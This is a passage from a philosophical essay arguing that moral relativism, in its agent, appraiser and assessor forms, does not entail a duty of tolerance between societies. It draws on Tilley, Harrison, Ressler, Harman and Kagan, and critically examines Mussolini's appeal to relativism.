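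Pérez-Navarro also overstates his case when he says that assessor relativism forbids suspended judgment. Assessor relativism removes one reason for suspending judgment, the thought that both sides are equally right, but others remain. Alice might not know enough about a practice to apply her standard to it, or her standard might not settle the case. Pérez-Navarro also allows that the relevant standard is sometimes not the assessor's own, as with the diner who has no preferences about food. Someone with no settled view about eating blood might be in a similar position, and she could accept assessor relativism without taking a side.

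Pérez-Navarro also argues that objectivists are no better off than contextualists. In his view, objectivists who think they know the objective standard must think themselves infallible and will tend to be intolerant, while those who admit they might be wrong about it can never be certain and must suspend judgment. But people can hold a view firmly while admitting that they could be mistaken. A doctor who is nearly sure that a patient has appendicitis does not suspend judgment about whether to operate. Pérez-Navarro replies that objectivists who condemn female genital mutilation without waiting for certainty are really behaving like relativists, but he has not shown that only relativists may hold opinions they are not certain of.

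Even if Pérez-Navarro were right about both contextualism and assessor relativism, this would not support T. By "tolerance" he mostly means accepting that other people have a right to say what they say, whereas T is about what societies do to one another. Someone who had suspended judgment about female genital mutilation would not disapprove of it and so would have nothing to tolerate. Someone who condemns it, as Pérez-Navarro thinks an assessor relativist in Alice's position must, still has to decide whether to interfere. He claims only that relativism makes tolerance possible, and agrees that relativism does not entail it.

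### Lyons on incoherence

Relativists also have to explain how both sides of a moral dispute can be right without contradiction. The philosopher David Lyons raised this problem in *Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence* (1976), and MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons* (2009) sets out his argument. In one example, a woman called Claudia has an abortion. One person, following her group's norms, judges that it was wrong, and another, following his, judges that it was not. Relativists seem to say that both judgments are valid, but the second looks like a denial of the first, so a theory that accepts both seems to accept a contradiction.

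Lyons thought this was mainly a problem for appraiser relativism. Agent relativists consult only the norms of Claudia's group, so they get a single verdict unless she belongs to several groups whose norms conflict. Kagan mentions someone who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob.

Relativists can try to avoid the contradiction by making the *justification* of moral judgments relative. Lyons discussed a version of this idea that he found in R. M. Hare, on which a judgment is justified if it follows, given reasonable beliefs about the facts, from principles that a person has accepted after proper reflection. Two people could then be justified in making opposite judgments, just as two people with different evidence can be justified in making opposite forecasts about rain, although one forecast will be wrong. An objectivist can therefore accept that A and B might both be justified in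 what they believe about T although one of them is wrong. A relativist must add that there is no correct answer about T. Lyons doubted that we would then still understand "justified", because we normally explain it by contrast with "correct".

Another option is to make the *meaning* of moral judgments relative. The first person's judgment about Claudia would mean that the abortion violated her group's norms, and the second person's would mean that it did not violate his. Both judgments can be true, but then the two people do not disagree. Likewise, if T is about A's code whenever people in A assert it, and about B's code whenever people in B deny it, A and B do not disagree about T. A relativist might say that they still have conflicting *attitudes* toward the invasion. Lyons replied that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs, and that it is unclear how beliefs about two different codes could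 produce attitudes that really conflict. His reply is not decisive, because two generals can want incompatible outcomes without disagreeing about any fact. But a conflict of aims can exist between any two armies, and it does not give B a moral reason to turn back.

Assessor relativism is a more recent answer. MacFarlane holds that a claim can be accurate as assessed from one context and inaccurate as assessed from another, but no context makes both a claim and its denial accurate. T is accurate and its denial inaccurate from A's standpoint, and the reverse is true from B's. Nobody has to accept a contradiction, but A and B still disagree because each has to regard the other as wrong.

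Boghossian, in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, thinks that this sort of difficulty defeats every form of relativism. Relativists need the two sides to disagree genuinely and to have "equally valid" views, and he argues that no version can provide both. MacFarlane replies that assessor relativists can treat opposing views as equally valid in a reasonable sense. Each side can recognize that the other was entitled to make its claim, because the claim was accurate by the speaker's own standard.

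MacFarlane's reply may keep his theory coherent, but it does little to help people who want to base tolerance on relativism. They usually hope that if all moralities are equally valid, nobody has the right to override anyone else's. On MacFarlane's view, the general was entitled to *assert* that B ought to invade, but it does not follow that he is entitled to invade, or that A's people are entitled to be left alone.

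### Why moral relativism does not refute itself

The charge that relativism refutes itself is a different argument, aimed at the view that *all* truth is relative. Boghossian summarizes it as a dilemma. If that view is true only from the relativists' perspective, everyone else can ignore it. If it is true from every perspective, at least one truth is not relative, and the view is false.

As Boghossian says, this does not obviously apply to moral relativism, which is a theory only about moral judgments. "Moral judgments are true only relative to a moral code" is usually meant as a statement about morality, not as a moral judgment. It can therefore be true for everyone without being a counterexample to itself, just as someone can say in English that no French sentence contains a certain word.

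But T is a moral judgment, so relativists who call it true for everyone are inconsistent in the way Williams identified, unless they can explain why tolerance is the one exception to their relativism. Lyons's problem arises whether or not relativists say anything about tolerance.

Extending relativism to all truth would not support T. Tilley observes that if every truth holds only within some framework of belief, then people outside the relevant frameworks need not accept the claim that people must reject universal moral truths. Nor would they need to accept any argument for tolerance that relied on that claim.

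### Is intolerance right in intolerant societies?

Textbooks usually argue more directly that relativism does not entail a duty of tolerance. If morality is relative to culture, they say, then an act is right whenever it is customary in the society of the person who does it. Intolerance is customary in some societies, so it is right in those societies and may even be a duty.

Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, agrees that relativism does not lead to tolerance, but he thinks this argument is unsound. It depends on the premise that an act is right *if and only if* it is customary. Relativists could mean only that custom is necessary for rightness, not that it is sufficient. Tilley compares the claim that being a bachelor depends on one's marital status, which nobody takes to mean that unmarried women are bachelors. Likewise, an act could be customary and still be wrong for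 some other reason, so the fact that a society is customarily intolerant would not be enough to make its intolerance right.

Tilley defends the weaker reading as more charitable. On the stronger reading, we could find out what is right in a society by taking a poll of its habits, which he regards as absurd. He concedes that relativists have often written as if they held the stronger view. Ruth Benedict's description of morality as "socially approved habits" sounds like the stronger view.

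On the weaker reading, relativists have to say what else an act needs, besides being customary, to be right. If this further condition also varies with culture, intolerant acts might meet it in a sufficiently intolerant culture. If it is the same everywhere (for example, that the act must not harm innocent people), then part of morality is not relative. That part might well support tolerance, but an objectivist could accept it too.

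Tilley's reply blocks the conclusion that B is right to interfere with A. But a universal duty of tolerance fails even on his reading. Suppose that B's people regularly interfere with their neighbors, and that holding back is contrary to their customs. Then:

1. It is right for B to hold back only if holding back is customary in B.
2. Holding back is not customary in B.
3. So it is not right for B to hold back.
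4. B can have a duty to hold back only if it would be right to do so.
5. So B has no duty to hold back.

Step 4 relies on the ordinary assumption that morality never requires anyone to act wrongly. Step 2 can hold even if aggressive societies leave most of their neighbors alone most of the time. The example needs only one possible society in which holding back goes against custom, and B's code commands B to interfere. The textbook conclusion should therefore be slightly weaker. Relativism leaves B without a duty to be tolerant, but it need not make intolerance right in B.

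It might even leave B with no right option. Interfering is customary in B, but on Tilley's reading it could still be wrong for some other reason, and holding back is not right either. This result is awkward for relativists, but it does not help A, since B would be no more obliged to stay out than to invade.

Tilley's own case against deriving tolerance from relativism rests on an ambiguity in the phrase "impose our morality", not on this consequence. In his 1998 article, he defines agent relativism so that custom *is* sufficient for rightness, and he makes the textbook objection that such a theory "can be used to condone extreme intolerance of other cultures".

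The weaker reading does give some societies a duty of tolerance, but these societies already leave their neighbors alone. If a society has no custom of interfering with its neighbors, it would not be right for it to start, so it ought not to interfere.

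## The ambiguous phrases that make the inference look valid

No form of relativism considered so far gives every society a duty of tolerance, but many people still find the inference natural. Part of the reason may be social. Moss (2025) reports experiments in which people saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists. This could explain why people associate relativism with tolerance, but not why the argument can look valid even to a careful reader.

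Williams blamed the inference on a shift from "right for the Ashanti" to "right". Other philosophers have found similar shifts in three phrases used in arguments from relativism to tolerance: "one system is as good as another", "we cannot impose our morality on other cultures" and "no one has a right to interfere". Each phrase has one meaning that at least some relativists can accept and another that would support tolerance. The argument seems to work when people don't distinguish between the two.

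### "One system is as good as another"

People often sum up relativism by saying that one moral system is as good as another. In *Relativism and Tolerance* (1976), which Ressler considers the clearest analysis of the subject, the philosopher Geoffrey Harrison pointed out that "as good as" can have a moral or a nonmoral meaning.

On the nonmoral reading, the phrase compares the logical features of moral systems, such as whether their principles are consistent and whether they follow from facts alone. Society A's tolerant code may do no better on these tests than society B's, which commands B to suppress polygamy everywhere, since both may be consistent and perhaps neither follows from facts alone. Relativists can accept this, but it gives B no reason to tolerate polygamy in other societies.

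Spelling works much the same way. "Color" is correct in American English and "colour" in British English, and there is no further fact about which is correct. An American teacher who knows this may still mark "colour" wrong in a spelling test. Whether she should depends on what the test is for, and she can't work that out from the fact that neither spelling is better.

On the moral reading, one system is as good as another if it is morally no worse. This reading seems to come much closer to supporting tolerance, because it seems wrong to suppress a way of life that is morally as good as one's own. Harrison thought people are tempted to read the phrase this way because of the word "good", although relativism does not require it. By B's standard, a code that permits polygamy is worse than one that forbids it. Some people's morality may rank all codes equally, but that ranking does not come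 from relativism.

The moral reading also supports tolerance less than it seems to. If every moral system is morally as good as every other, then B's intolerant system, which commands invasions, is as good as A's tolerant one, which forbids them. Someone who wants B to stay out of A needs to say that tolerance is better, at least in this respect, which contradicts the moral reading.

Harrison made the related point that anyone who adopts a morality has to reject at least some parts of any incompatible rival. A person who comes to believe that everyone ought to be tolerant has therefore rejected part of B's code, and can no longer say that it is as good as any other. Ressler considers this a version of the "paradox of tolerance", Karl Popper's argument that the intolerant will destroy a society with unlimited tolerance. Popper's worry was practical, but Harrison's point would hold even if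 no intolerant person ever did any harm.

### The doctor and the refused transfusion

Harrison also distinguished observers, who describe and compare moral systems from outside, from participants, who use a moral system to decide what to do. Relativism is a theory about moral systems, so whether it is true is a question for observers. Being tolerant, or urging others to be tolerant, is something participants do. Harrison concluded that relativists, simply as relativists, can say nothing for or against tolerance from a moral point of view. A relativist who recommends tolerance "becomes a user of a moral system".

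A linguist can describe how two dialects form the past tense without using either, but she has to speak in some dialect when she tells a friend what she did yesterday. Her research does not determine which one she should use. Likewise, a relativist can campaign for tolerance, but her reasons have to come from the morality she lives by. Pérez-Navarro relied on a similar idea when he denied that Alice could judge between herself and Beth from outside her own standard.

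Some people would reply that relativism leaves participants with no right answer, and that when there is no right answer, the decent thing is to let others decide for themselves. Harrison's main example was meant to address this kind of reply. A doctor has to decide whether to give a blood transfusion to a child whose parents object on religious grounds. The doctor may think that since nobody can say which side is right, it is not his place to decide. He is treating "Who should decide?" as a question to settle before "What should I do?"

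Harrison argued that the first question is part of the second. If the doctor leaves the decision to the parents, he has decided to put their judgment above his own, and so the child will not get the blood. He may have good reasons. Perhaps he thinks that parents have authority over their children's treatment, or fears that families like this one will stop coming to the hospital. But these are a participant's reasons, and he has to weigh them against the child's life. If relativism leaves him no neutral reason to give the transfusion, it also leaves him none to defer to the parents.

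The inference to tolerance often relies on the feeling that deferring means not taking part. That mistake is much harder to make at a child's bedside than about a distant society, where doing nothing takes no effort and the people who suffer from it are out of sight.

The example is limited because the doctor and the parents probably live in the same society, so someone who thinks morality is relative to societies could say that a single code governs them all. But Harrison's point applies just as well to two societies. B's government can invade A, impose sanctions, protest or do nothing, and it needs a reason for doing nothing as much as for any other option.

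### "We cannot impose our morality"

According to Tilley, many people reason that relativism prevents us from imposing our morality on other cultures, that we must therefore refrain from imposing it, and that to refrain is to be tolerant. He finds three things that "we cannot impose our morality" could mean:

- **Judging.** We cannot say that people in another culture are obligated to do what we are obligated to do and be confident that this is true.
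- **Forcing.** We cannot force people in another culture to comply with a moral demand simply because we are subject to it.
- **Victimizing.** We cannot make people in another culture the victims of our morality, which we do whenever we harm innocent people as a result of our moral views.

The last of these may sound odd, because people usually talk about imposing a morality on those who are expected to follow it. Tilley gives the example of killing animals for food. Most people think this is permissible, and many animals die because of that belief. A pig killed for food is a victim of the belief, even though nobody expects the pig to share it or live by it.

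People can also be victims of other people's morality. Tilley's example is the Crimean Tatars of the seventeenth century, who raided the Russians and Cossacks every year and sold their captives as slaves throughout the Ottoman Empire. The Tatars thought this was permissible, and Tilley supposes that some thought it was a duty, since everyone had to do a share of the work. The captives were therefore victims of the Tatars' morality as well as of the Tatars.

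With the meanings marked, the argument for tolerance becomes:

1. If relativism is true, we cannot impose (*judging*) our morality on people in other cultures.
2. So we must refrain from imposing (*judging*) our morality on them.
3. To refrain from imposing (*forcing* and *victimizing*) our morality on others is to be tolerant of them.
4. Therefore, relativism requires us to be tolerant of people in other cultures.

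In the first step, "impose" has to mean judging others, because relativism, as Tilley defines it, is about which moral judgments are true. In the third, it has to mean forcing or victimizing them, because tolerance is about what people do to one another. Someone can refrain from judging others and still force or victimize them, so the conclusion does not follow. If "impose" had the same meaning throughout, either the first step or the third would be unsupported.

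Tilley imagines that the Tatars accept relativism. They can then agree that "We are obligated to conduct raids and enslave people" is true, while "Russians are obligated to conduct raids and enslave people" is false. They have given up any claim to impose their morality in the judging sense, but they never needed that claim to take slaves, since they can enslave people without believing that those people share their duties. They can therefore accept relativism and keep raiding without inconsistency.

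Tilley's definition of victimizing includes the word "innocent", but the argument works just as well without it. Relativists may ask whose standard determines who is innocent, since the Tatars may have thought that their captives were legitimate targets. But if imposing a morality on people includes harming them because of one's moral beliefs, the Tatars did that whether or not the captives were innocent by anyone's standard.

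Tilley mentions in passing that the step from 1 to 2 is also invalid. He does not explain why, but part of the trouble seems to be the word "cannot", which can mean that something is impossible ("you cannot square the circle") or forbidden ("you cannot park here"). In the first premise, it means that certain judgments will not come out true, but in the second step it becomes a prohibition. The inference would need the added premise that people ought not to make untrue judgments, which is a duty of honesty rather than tolerance.

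The first premise also depends on agent relativism, the kind Tilley has in mind. Under appraiser relativism, a critic from B can truly say that people in A are obligated to give up polygamy. Relativism would then allow her to impose her morality even in the judging sense, so the first premise would be false.

The argument is most tempting when applied to coercion, because agent relativism does rule out one justification for it. If A's people have no obligation to be monogamous, B's officials cannot justify forcing them to be monogamous by claiming to enforce their duty. But B may have other justifications, and its own code may require the coercion whether or not A's people have done anything wrong.

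### "No one has a right to interfere"

The third phrase sounds most like a moral principle, and people use it in arguments about real politics. Philosophy Now's *Are You A Garbled Relativist* imagines an authoritarian country that answers accusations from Amnesty International with "You have no right to judge, no right to interfere!" The article calls this reply "the perfect defence against a relativist".

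In *How Tolerant Must a Relativist Be?* (2001), Michael Wreen found an equivocation in the phrase "no one has a right to interfere". Ressler reports that the ambiguity becomes more complicated where there are several moral truths. Kim and Wreen repeated the point in *Relativism, Absolutism, and Tolerance* (2003) and argued that there is no deductive relation between relativism and tolerance, though the two are compatible.

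The phrase "has no right to" could mislead because it has two meanings. It can mean that doing something would be wrong, as when a stranger has no right to read my neighbor's mail. It can also mean only that someone has no special claim to do it. On a train without reservations, no passenger has a right to the last empty seat, since none could complain of an injustice if someone else took it first, but whoever sits there does nothing wrong.

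A duty of tolerance requires the meaning in the mail example. Relativism offers at most something like the meaning in the train example, that no society has a claim to interfere that everyone must recognize. If B says it is entitled to suppress polygamy in A, relativists can reply that this entitlement does not hold from every standpoint. That does not imply that B would be wrong to interfere, any more than the train example implies that the passenger should remain standing.

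The existence of several moral truths makes matters worse, because "no one has a right to interfere" could then mean either of the following:

1. No right to interfere is valid by every moral standard.
2. By every moral standard, there is no right to interfere.

Relativists can accept the first claim if they find even one code, such as A's, that forbids interference, but the second claim is false if any code, such as B's, permits it. The two sentences sound alike, but the first could be true even if nearly every society had a right, by its own standard, to invade its neighbors.

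The same reasoning works against the society that wants to be left alone. If B has no right to interfere that is valid by every standard, A has no such right to be free from interference either, because B's code does not recognize one. People who use the phrase to defend other cultures apply relativism to the intruder's claim but not to the claim of the people who live there.

The authoritarian government's defense is therefore flawed. An appraiser relativist at Amnesty International can answer that her own standard entitles her to judge, and that she need not defer to the government's denial if it is true only by the government's standard. An agent relativist has more difficulty answering, because on her view the government's conduct is wrong only if it violates the standard of the government's own society. But she can still ask whether the prisoners and their families accept the code that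 the government claims to speak for.

### If facts can have moral consequences

Harrison's argument assumes a gap between facts and values, so that no description of how things are can entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. If so, a relativist who moves from observing moral systems to participating in one derives no obligations from what she observed. Many philosophers reject this assumption. Harrison knew it was controversial and, according to Ressler, admitted that he was being dogmatic about it.

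The gap between facts and obligations may not be complete. Ann's promise to return a book seems to be a plain fact, and it seems to follow that she ought to return it, other things being equal. If some facts have moral consequences, the equal standing of moral systems might be one of them. It would then be legitimate to infer a participant's moral claim from an observer's description.

Ressler tries to show that relativism would not require tolerance even then. He replaces "one system is as good as another" with the blander claim that there is "equity" between rival systems, so that the argument cannot depend on the word "good". He then asks how someone who rejects the gap might get from equity to tolerance. He answers with a "mirroring requirement", under which anyone who recognizes relativism should respond to it in a way that reflects its structure. If I admit that your morality and mine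 have equal standing but treat mine as the only true one, I seem to be a hypocrite. Ressler is not convinced that anyone can justify this requirement, but he grants it for the sake of argument.

He then points out that people can value a fact positively, negatively or neutrally, and that each attitude to equity leads to a different response:

| Attitude to equity | How it reflects equal standing | Response |
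|---|---|---|
| Positive | All systems are equally good | Tolerance |
| Negative | All systems are equally bad, including one's own | Apathy or contempt |
| Neutral | All systems start level, as rivals | Competition |

The negative response is a kind of nihilism. A believer who concludes that her own morality is no better founded than one she despises may come to despise both. This meets the mirroring requirement because she treats the two equally.

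Ressler finds the neutral response the most interesting. Moral systems compete for followers and resources, and people can recognize that their rivals stand on equal terms and still try to beat them. He compares this to sport, where an athlete may regard her opponents as worthy rivals and even as friends but still do her best to defeat them during a match. No result is final, because there is always another season.

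Competition can also be much less friendly. Ressler notes that someone who dislikes competition may want to destroy every rival system, along with its adherents, to end the relativism that caused it. Someone more benevolent may want to convert everybody to a single system, perhaps for the economic benefits, without believing that the others are less valid. People who do not want to join may not consider this benevolent.

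The comparison with sport makes competition between societies seem safer than it may be, because athletes agree on rules that forbid them to injure each other, and societies with different moralities may have no such agreement. If Ressler wants the competition to stay within limits, he needs a shared norm of fair play, which relativism does not supply. Without one, the neutral response could take the form of war. But this does not weaken his argument, because he only has to show that some response other than tolerance satisfies the requirement, and war between acknowledged equals would also satisfy it.

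Ressler may even have conceded too much to the case for tolerance. Someone who regards all moral systems as equally good is affirming them rather than tolerating them, while someone who feels contempt, which is a form of disapproval, can still choose to leave others alone. The attitude people hope to derive from relativism therefore does not fit neatly into any row of the table.

Ressler admits that there may be other ways to reject the gap between facts and values that would let a duty of tolerance follow from relativism. But any such way would undermine relativism. If the fact of relativism entailed a duty of tolerance for everyone, B would have that duty even though B's code rejects it, so at least one moral truth would not be relative.

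### Mussolini's relativism

Tilley ends his article by quoting Benito Mussolini, who drew the opposite conclusion from the one relativism's admirers expect. Mussolini says that "relativism is simply a fact" and that nothing is more relativistic than fascist attitudes and activity. He adds that the modern relativist infers from the equal value of all ideologies that everybody has the right to create his own and to try to enforce it "with all the energy of which he is capable".

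Tilley took the quotation from Henry Veatch's *Rational Man* (1962), which cites Mussolini's book *Diuturna* as the source. The words first appeared in Mussolini's article "Relativism and Fascism" in the newspaper *Il Popolo d'Italia* on November 22, 1921, less than a year before he came to power. The Italian text, available in *Cos'è il fascismo* (2019), an e-book edition of his articles and speeches, differs from the English quotation in ways that matter.

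The inference about equal value comes from the Italian writer Adriano Tilgher, whom Mussolini was quoting with approval. Tilgher had described fascism as pure activism transplanted into politics. His book was about contemporary relativists, and The Online Books Page's *More about Adriano Tilgher* lists a subtitle that includes Einstein and Spengler, so the book covered much more than morality. Tilgher also wrote that all ideologies are equally *fictions*, a phrase Tilley's version omits. Someone who thinks every ideology is a fiction is closer to moral skepticism than to relativism.

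"Relativism is simply a fact" is also misleading out of context. Mussolini was contrasting Germany, where he said relativism was a daring theoretical construction, with Italy, where it was "only a fact". He meant that fascists practiced relativism, not that it was true. As evidence, he boasted that they had called themselves aristocrats and democrats, revolutionaries and reactionaries, pacifists and antipacifists, as the occasion required. This sounds more like opportunism than a theory of moral truth. Tilley concedes that Mussolini may not have held the kind of relativism he is discussing, but doubts that the difference would much affect how tolerant a person is.

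Even with these corrections, the inference that Mussolini endorsed leads from the equal value of all ideologies to something that other relativists think equal value forbids. In the original Italian, Tilgher's modern relativist claims a right to *impose* his ideology. He makes the same kind of mistake as the other relativists, because a right that everybody has, whatever their moral standard, is no more relative than a duty that everybody has. In the same passage, Tilgher recalled that ancient skeptics had started from the equal value of all opinions and concluded that the only thing to do was to stop judging and acting. If the premise is consistent, his relativist's conclusion and theirs cannot both follow from it, and there is no good reason to think that either does.

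Relativism alone cannot explain the direction Mussolini took. In his article, he wrote that the nation was the only point of reference fascists needed to get moving. A relativist who valued peace above all could have agreed with him that all ideologies have equal value without joining the fascists.

Different kinds of writers have used Mussolini to discredit relativism. Stephen Hicks reproduces the quotation, without Tilgher's name, to suggest that postmodern thinkers on the left reason like fascists. The magazine The Philosopher mentions him in a discussion of relativism and right-wing populism in the time of Donald Trump. But a theory is not false because a bad man appealed to it. His appeal does not even establish that the theory influenced him, since he may have appealed to it after deciding what he wanted to do.

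If Mussolini was sincerely a relativist, his case refutes the claim that accepting relativism *always* makes people tolerant. It cannot refute the weaker claim that relativism usually makes them tolerant, just as one heavy smoker who lives to a hundred does not show that smoking is harmless. To test the weaker claim, researchers would have to compare many relativists with many objectivists.

Mussolini's behavior also doesn't settle whether relativism entails a duty of tolerance. People often fail to see what their beliefs commit them to, or see it and ignore it. If relativism did entail such a duty, Mussolini would have violated it. The imaginary general from B is better evidence against the entailment, because he can accept relativism and still call for an invasion without contradicting himself. He claims a right to impose his values only by his own society's standard, whereas the relativist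 Mussolini describes gives everybody that right.

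## The repair that judges agents by their own society's standards

B's code commands it to invade A, but many societies are not like B. Many people already believe that one should leave others alone unless they are doing something wrong. If relativism changes what counts as wrong, it might give these people a new reason for tolerance. Bennigson bases his defense of vulgar relativism on a similar idea.

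According to Ressler, Bennigson combines agent relativism, which judges people by their own society's standard, with principles about interference that people already find plausible. To see how such an argument works, imagine a third society, C, which forbids polygamy but also has a rule about when to leave foreigners alone:

1. People act wrongly only if they violate the moral code of their own society.
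2. A's polygamists do not violate A's code.
3. So A's polygamists are not acting wrongly.
4. A society may interfere with what people elsewhere do only if those people are acting wrongly.
5. So C may not interfere with A's polygamists.

Step 4, the interference principle, comes from C's own moral code. The conclusion is therefore true relative to that code, and a relativist can assert it without using "wrong" in the nonrelative sense that Williams objected to. The argument also avoids his complaint about the claim that leaving the Ashanti alone was good for Britain. C has to hold back because A's polygamists have done nothing wrong, not because holding back is useful to C.

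Ressler is not sure that relativism contributes anything here. It does, because disagreement about polygamy does not lead to tolerance even when we add the interference principle. An objectivist in C who thinks polygamy is wrong for everyone will think that A's polygamists are acting wrongly, so the principle gives her no reason to leave them alone. If she becomes an agent relativist and changes none of her other views, the principle does give her a reason. It would not if she became an appraiser relativist, because A's polygamists would still be acting wrongly by C's standard. This fits Bennigson's claim that only some types of relativism provide particular grounds for tolerance, and that the type David Wong used to defend tolerance is not one of them.

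So Williams was too hasty if he thought nobody could consistently argue from relativism to tolerance. Accepting agent relativism would make a difference for people in C. But the argument gives B no duty, because B's code lacks the interference principle.

The interference principle even forbids C to stop B's soldiers from invading A, because the soldiers are following B's code and so are not acting wrongly. If A's code contains the same principle, A may not resist them either. A society of agent relativists who took the principle literally could defend itself only against invaders who were violating their own moral code.

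### Other grounds for interfering

Hardly anyone accepts the interference principle in this strict form. Health officials may quarantine a traveler who has caught a dangerous disease. If a sleepwalker picks up a kitchen knife, his family may take it away. Neither of them has done anything wrong, but other people need protection from them.

A more plausible principle is that we need a good reason to interfere with people, most commonly that they are doing wrong. If a foreign practice is right by its agents' code, this reason is missing, but there may be others. Someone who frees a captive from an Aztec temple need not think that the priests are acting wrongly. It may be enough that the captive is about to die and does not want to. Whether this is enough depends on the rescuer's own code, since the rescuer is the one interfering.

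With this change, the argument still supports some tolerance. If everyone in a polygamous marriage in A is an adult who chose it freely, C may have no good reason to interfere once it accepts that the spouses are doing nothing wrong. But if families in A force young girls to marry, C can cite the girls' safety as a reason to interfere. The argument therefore works best for practices with no unwilling victims, which many objectivists would leave alone anyway. It is much weaker for slavery and human sacrifice, the practices that Stace feared relativists would tolerate.

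Agent relativism may still restrict *how* C interferes. People usually think that only wrongdoers deserve punishment, whereas preventing harm does not require anyone to be at fault. A relativist in C might therefore approve of freeing the captive but object to putting the priests on trial afterward. Agent relativism gives some support to this restriction, which is weaker than a duty of tolerance.

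It is also unclear whether C's resulting attitude is tolerance. Once people in C decide that A's polygamists are doing nothing wrong, they may have nothing left to tolerate. They might still disapprove of the practice without faulting the people who follow it, for example because they think it makes wives unhappy. But then the wives' unhappiness could be a reason to interfere. For C to have a duty of tolerance, its remaining objection must be strong enough to count as disapproval but too weak to justify interfering. Some objections meet both conditions, but agent relativism does not guarantee that C's objection to a given practice will.

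### Hitler and the limits of "ought"

Gilbert Harman's version of relativism is a good test of whether limits on moral judgment lead to limits on action. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he distinguished what he called inner judgments from other moral judgments. We make an inner judgment when we say someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of* him to do it. As Ressler explains, Harman thought that we make such judgments only about people we suppose the relevant moral considerations could motivate. He regarded Hitler as "beyond the motivational reach" of those considerations, so on his view it is a mistake to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews.

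Harman's restriction applies only to inner judgments, so it is not the general refusal to judge that people associate with relativism. We can still call a man evil or an institution unjust. Harman imagined intelligent aliens who land on Earth and do not care whether they hurt us. He thought that it would be odd to say they ought not to attack us, but that we would still regard them as enemies and fight them off.

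In his 1978 article, Harman gave a less exotic example. He was inclined to think that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing people for gain, and not because they are ignorant, irrational or mentally ill. If so, the moral demand not to kill does not apply to them, although it applies to most of their neighbors. It would be strange to infer that the police should leave these criminals alone, since the police have to protect the people they might kill, and the criminals' indifference to morality makes that protection more urgent.

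If we could interfere only with people who ought to act differently, the worst people would have the strongest claim to be left alone. A guard at a Nazi camp might know that what he is doing is wrong but be afraid to refuse. We can say that he ought to stop, because moral considerations could motivate him. If we could not say the same of his commander, who has no conscience, then under this rule we would be allowed to stop the guard but not the commander.

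Harman's theory might in any case let us say that some committed Nazis ought not to have taken part in the murder of Jews. In 1978, he granted that a moral demand applies to people who reject it only because they do not know the relevant facts or have reasoned badly. Nazi ideology contained many falsehoods about Jews, and some of its followers might have accepted the demand not to murder Jews if they had known the truth.

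Harman's theory also differs from the agent relativism in Bennigson's argument because it is based on what each agent accepts, or would accept if better informed, and not simply on the code of the agent's society. If it did lead to tolerance, it would protect foreign cultures but also individuals with unusual values, including the professional killer. People who want relativism to protect cultures would probably not welcome this.

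According to Ressler, the philosopher Max Hocutt thought Harman's argument needed supplementing. Harman's account of inner judgments did not answer critics who complained that relativism prevents outsiders from criticizing a society's morality. In *Must Relativists Tolerate Evil?* (1986), Hocutt replied that relativists can criticize a moral convention by appealing to "the interests of the people involved", without "transcendent standards of morality".

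Ressler takes Hocutt's suggestion to mean that a relativist might oppose Nazi atrocities because they were ultimately against the Nazis' own interests. That reason would have become less convincing with every German victory, and it leaves out the victims. But the people involved in an atrocity surely include its victims, and the suggestion is much better if their interests count too.

A relativist can say without qualification that the camps were terrible for the prisoners, because this is true whatever moral code one accepts. But a fact about the prisoners' interests does not settle what anyone should do. An outsider whose morality gave those prisoners no weight could admit that they were suffering and do nothing. The appeal to interests therefore works only for people whose own code requires them to care about the prisoners. Those people have a reason to interfere whether or not the guards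 violated German morality.

Hocutt's approach can also support restraint. If an invasion would kill more people than the practice it was meant to stop, the interests of the people involved count against invading. But this reason doesn't apply when a rescue would be easy and safe, so it cannot support a general duty of tolerance.

### Which code protects a practice

Bennigson's argument covers only practices that the agents' own code permits. If a government hides its torture of prisoners because its citizens would be appalled, it is probably violating its own society's morality, and agent relativism gives outsiders no reason to leave it alone. The same is often true of politicians who defend their conduct by invoking their country's values.

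It can be hard to tell what a society's moral code permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what people think their code says from what its fundamental standards imply. A relativist might say that American slavery ended partly because Americans came to accept the implications of values they already held. If so, slavery violated those values even while most slaveholders thought it permissible. An agent relativist who looked only at prevailing opinion would have told foreigners that the slaveholders were doing nothing wrong, but one who looked at fundamental standards could have said they were acting wrongly. The entry cautions that relativists may not be able to explain every case of moral progress this way.

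The problem is worse when a society's members disagree about its moral code. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan compares a moral code to the grammar of Mexican Spanish, which exists because speakers agree about most of it. Likewise, a code might belong to a society if enough of its members accept it. Where too few agree, he thinks relativists might say that morality has no answer to the question, or that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible.

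Suppose that nearly all the men in A accept polygamy and nearly all the women reject it, so that A has no settled view. Whether morality in A is silent about polygamy or permits it, the polygamists are not acting wrongly, and the strict interference principle protects them from interference by C. The principle would therefore protect a divided society as much as a unanimous one, even though half of the divided society's members might want outsiders to help.

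Even where most people accept a code, they may not have accepted it freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry considers the suggestion that a society's standards have authority because its members agreed to them through some kind of bargaining. But a few powerful people may have dictated the terms, and the others may have been prudent to go along. A dissident could reasonably ask why such an agreement should bind her, or why it should bind C, which was not a party to it.

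Kagan points out that if a society's code really permits slavery, then according to relativism, a reformer who says that slavery is wrong there is saying something false. She may still change people's minds by appealing to other values they share, and if she persuades enough of them, the code will change and her claim will become true. This is a reasonable account of how moral reform might work, but combined with the strict interference principle, it has the unfortunate consequence that C may not help the reformer while her society accepts slavery, because the slaveholders are not yet acting wrongly. C may help only after she has persuaded enough people to change the code, when she needs help least.

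Relativists also have to decide which code applies to people who are abroad. Kagan distinguishes a version of relativism that binds people to the code of the society they belong to from one that binds them to the code of the place where they are. Suppose a polygamous family from A settles in C but remains part of A's society. On the membership version, they are doing nothing wrong, so under the interference principle C's officials should not prosecute them. On the location version, they are acting wrongly as soon as they arrive, and C may prosecute.

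The location version looks more promising as a defense against invaders. When B's soldiers cross into A, A's code applies to them. If that code forbids interference, they act wrongly even though their own society ordered them to invade. But this protects only societies whose codes forbid interference, and only against people who enter them. B could still impose a blockade from outside A's borders. Kagan also suspects that most people who accept moral relativism have the membership version in mind, and on that version, B's code still applies to the soldiers when they are in A.

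### Relativism as a moral rule

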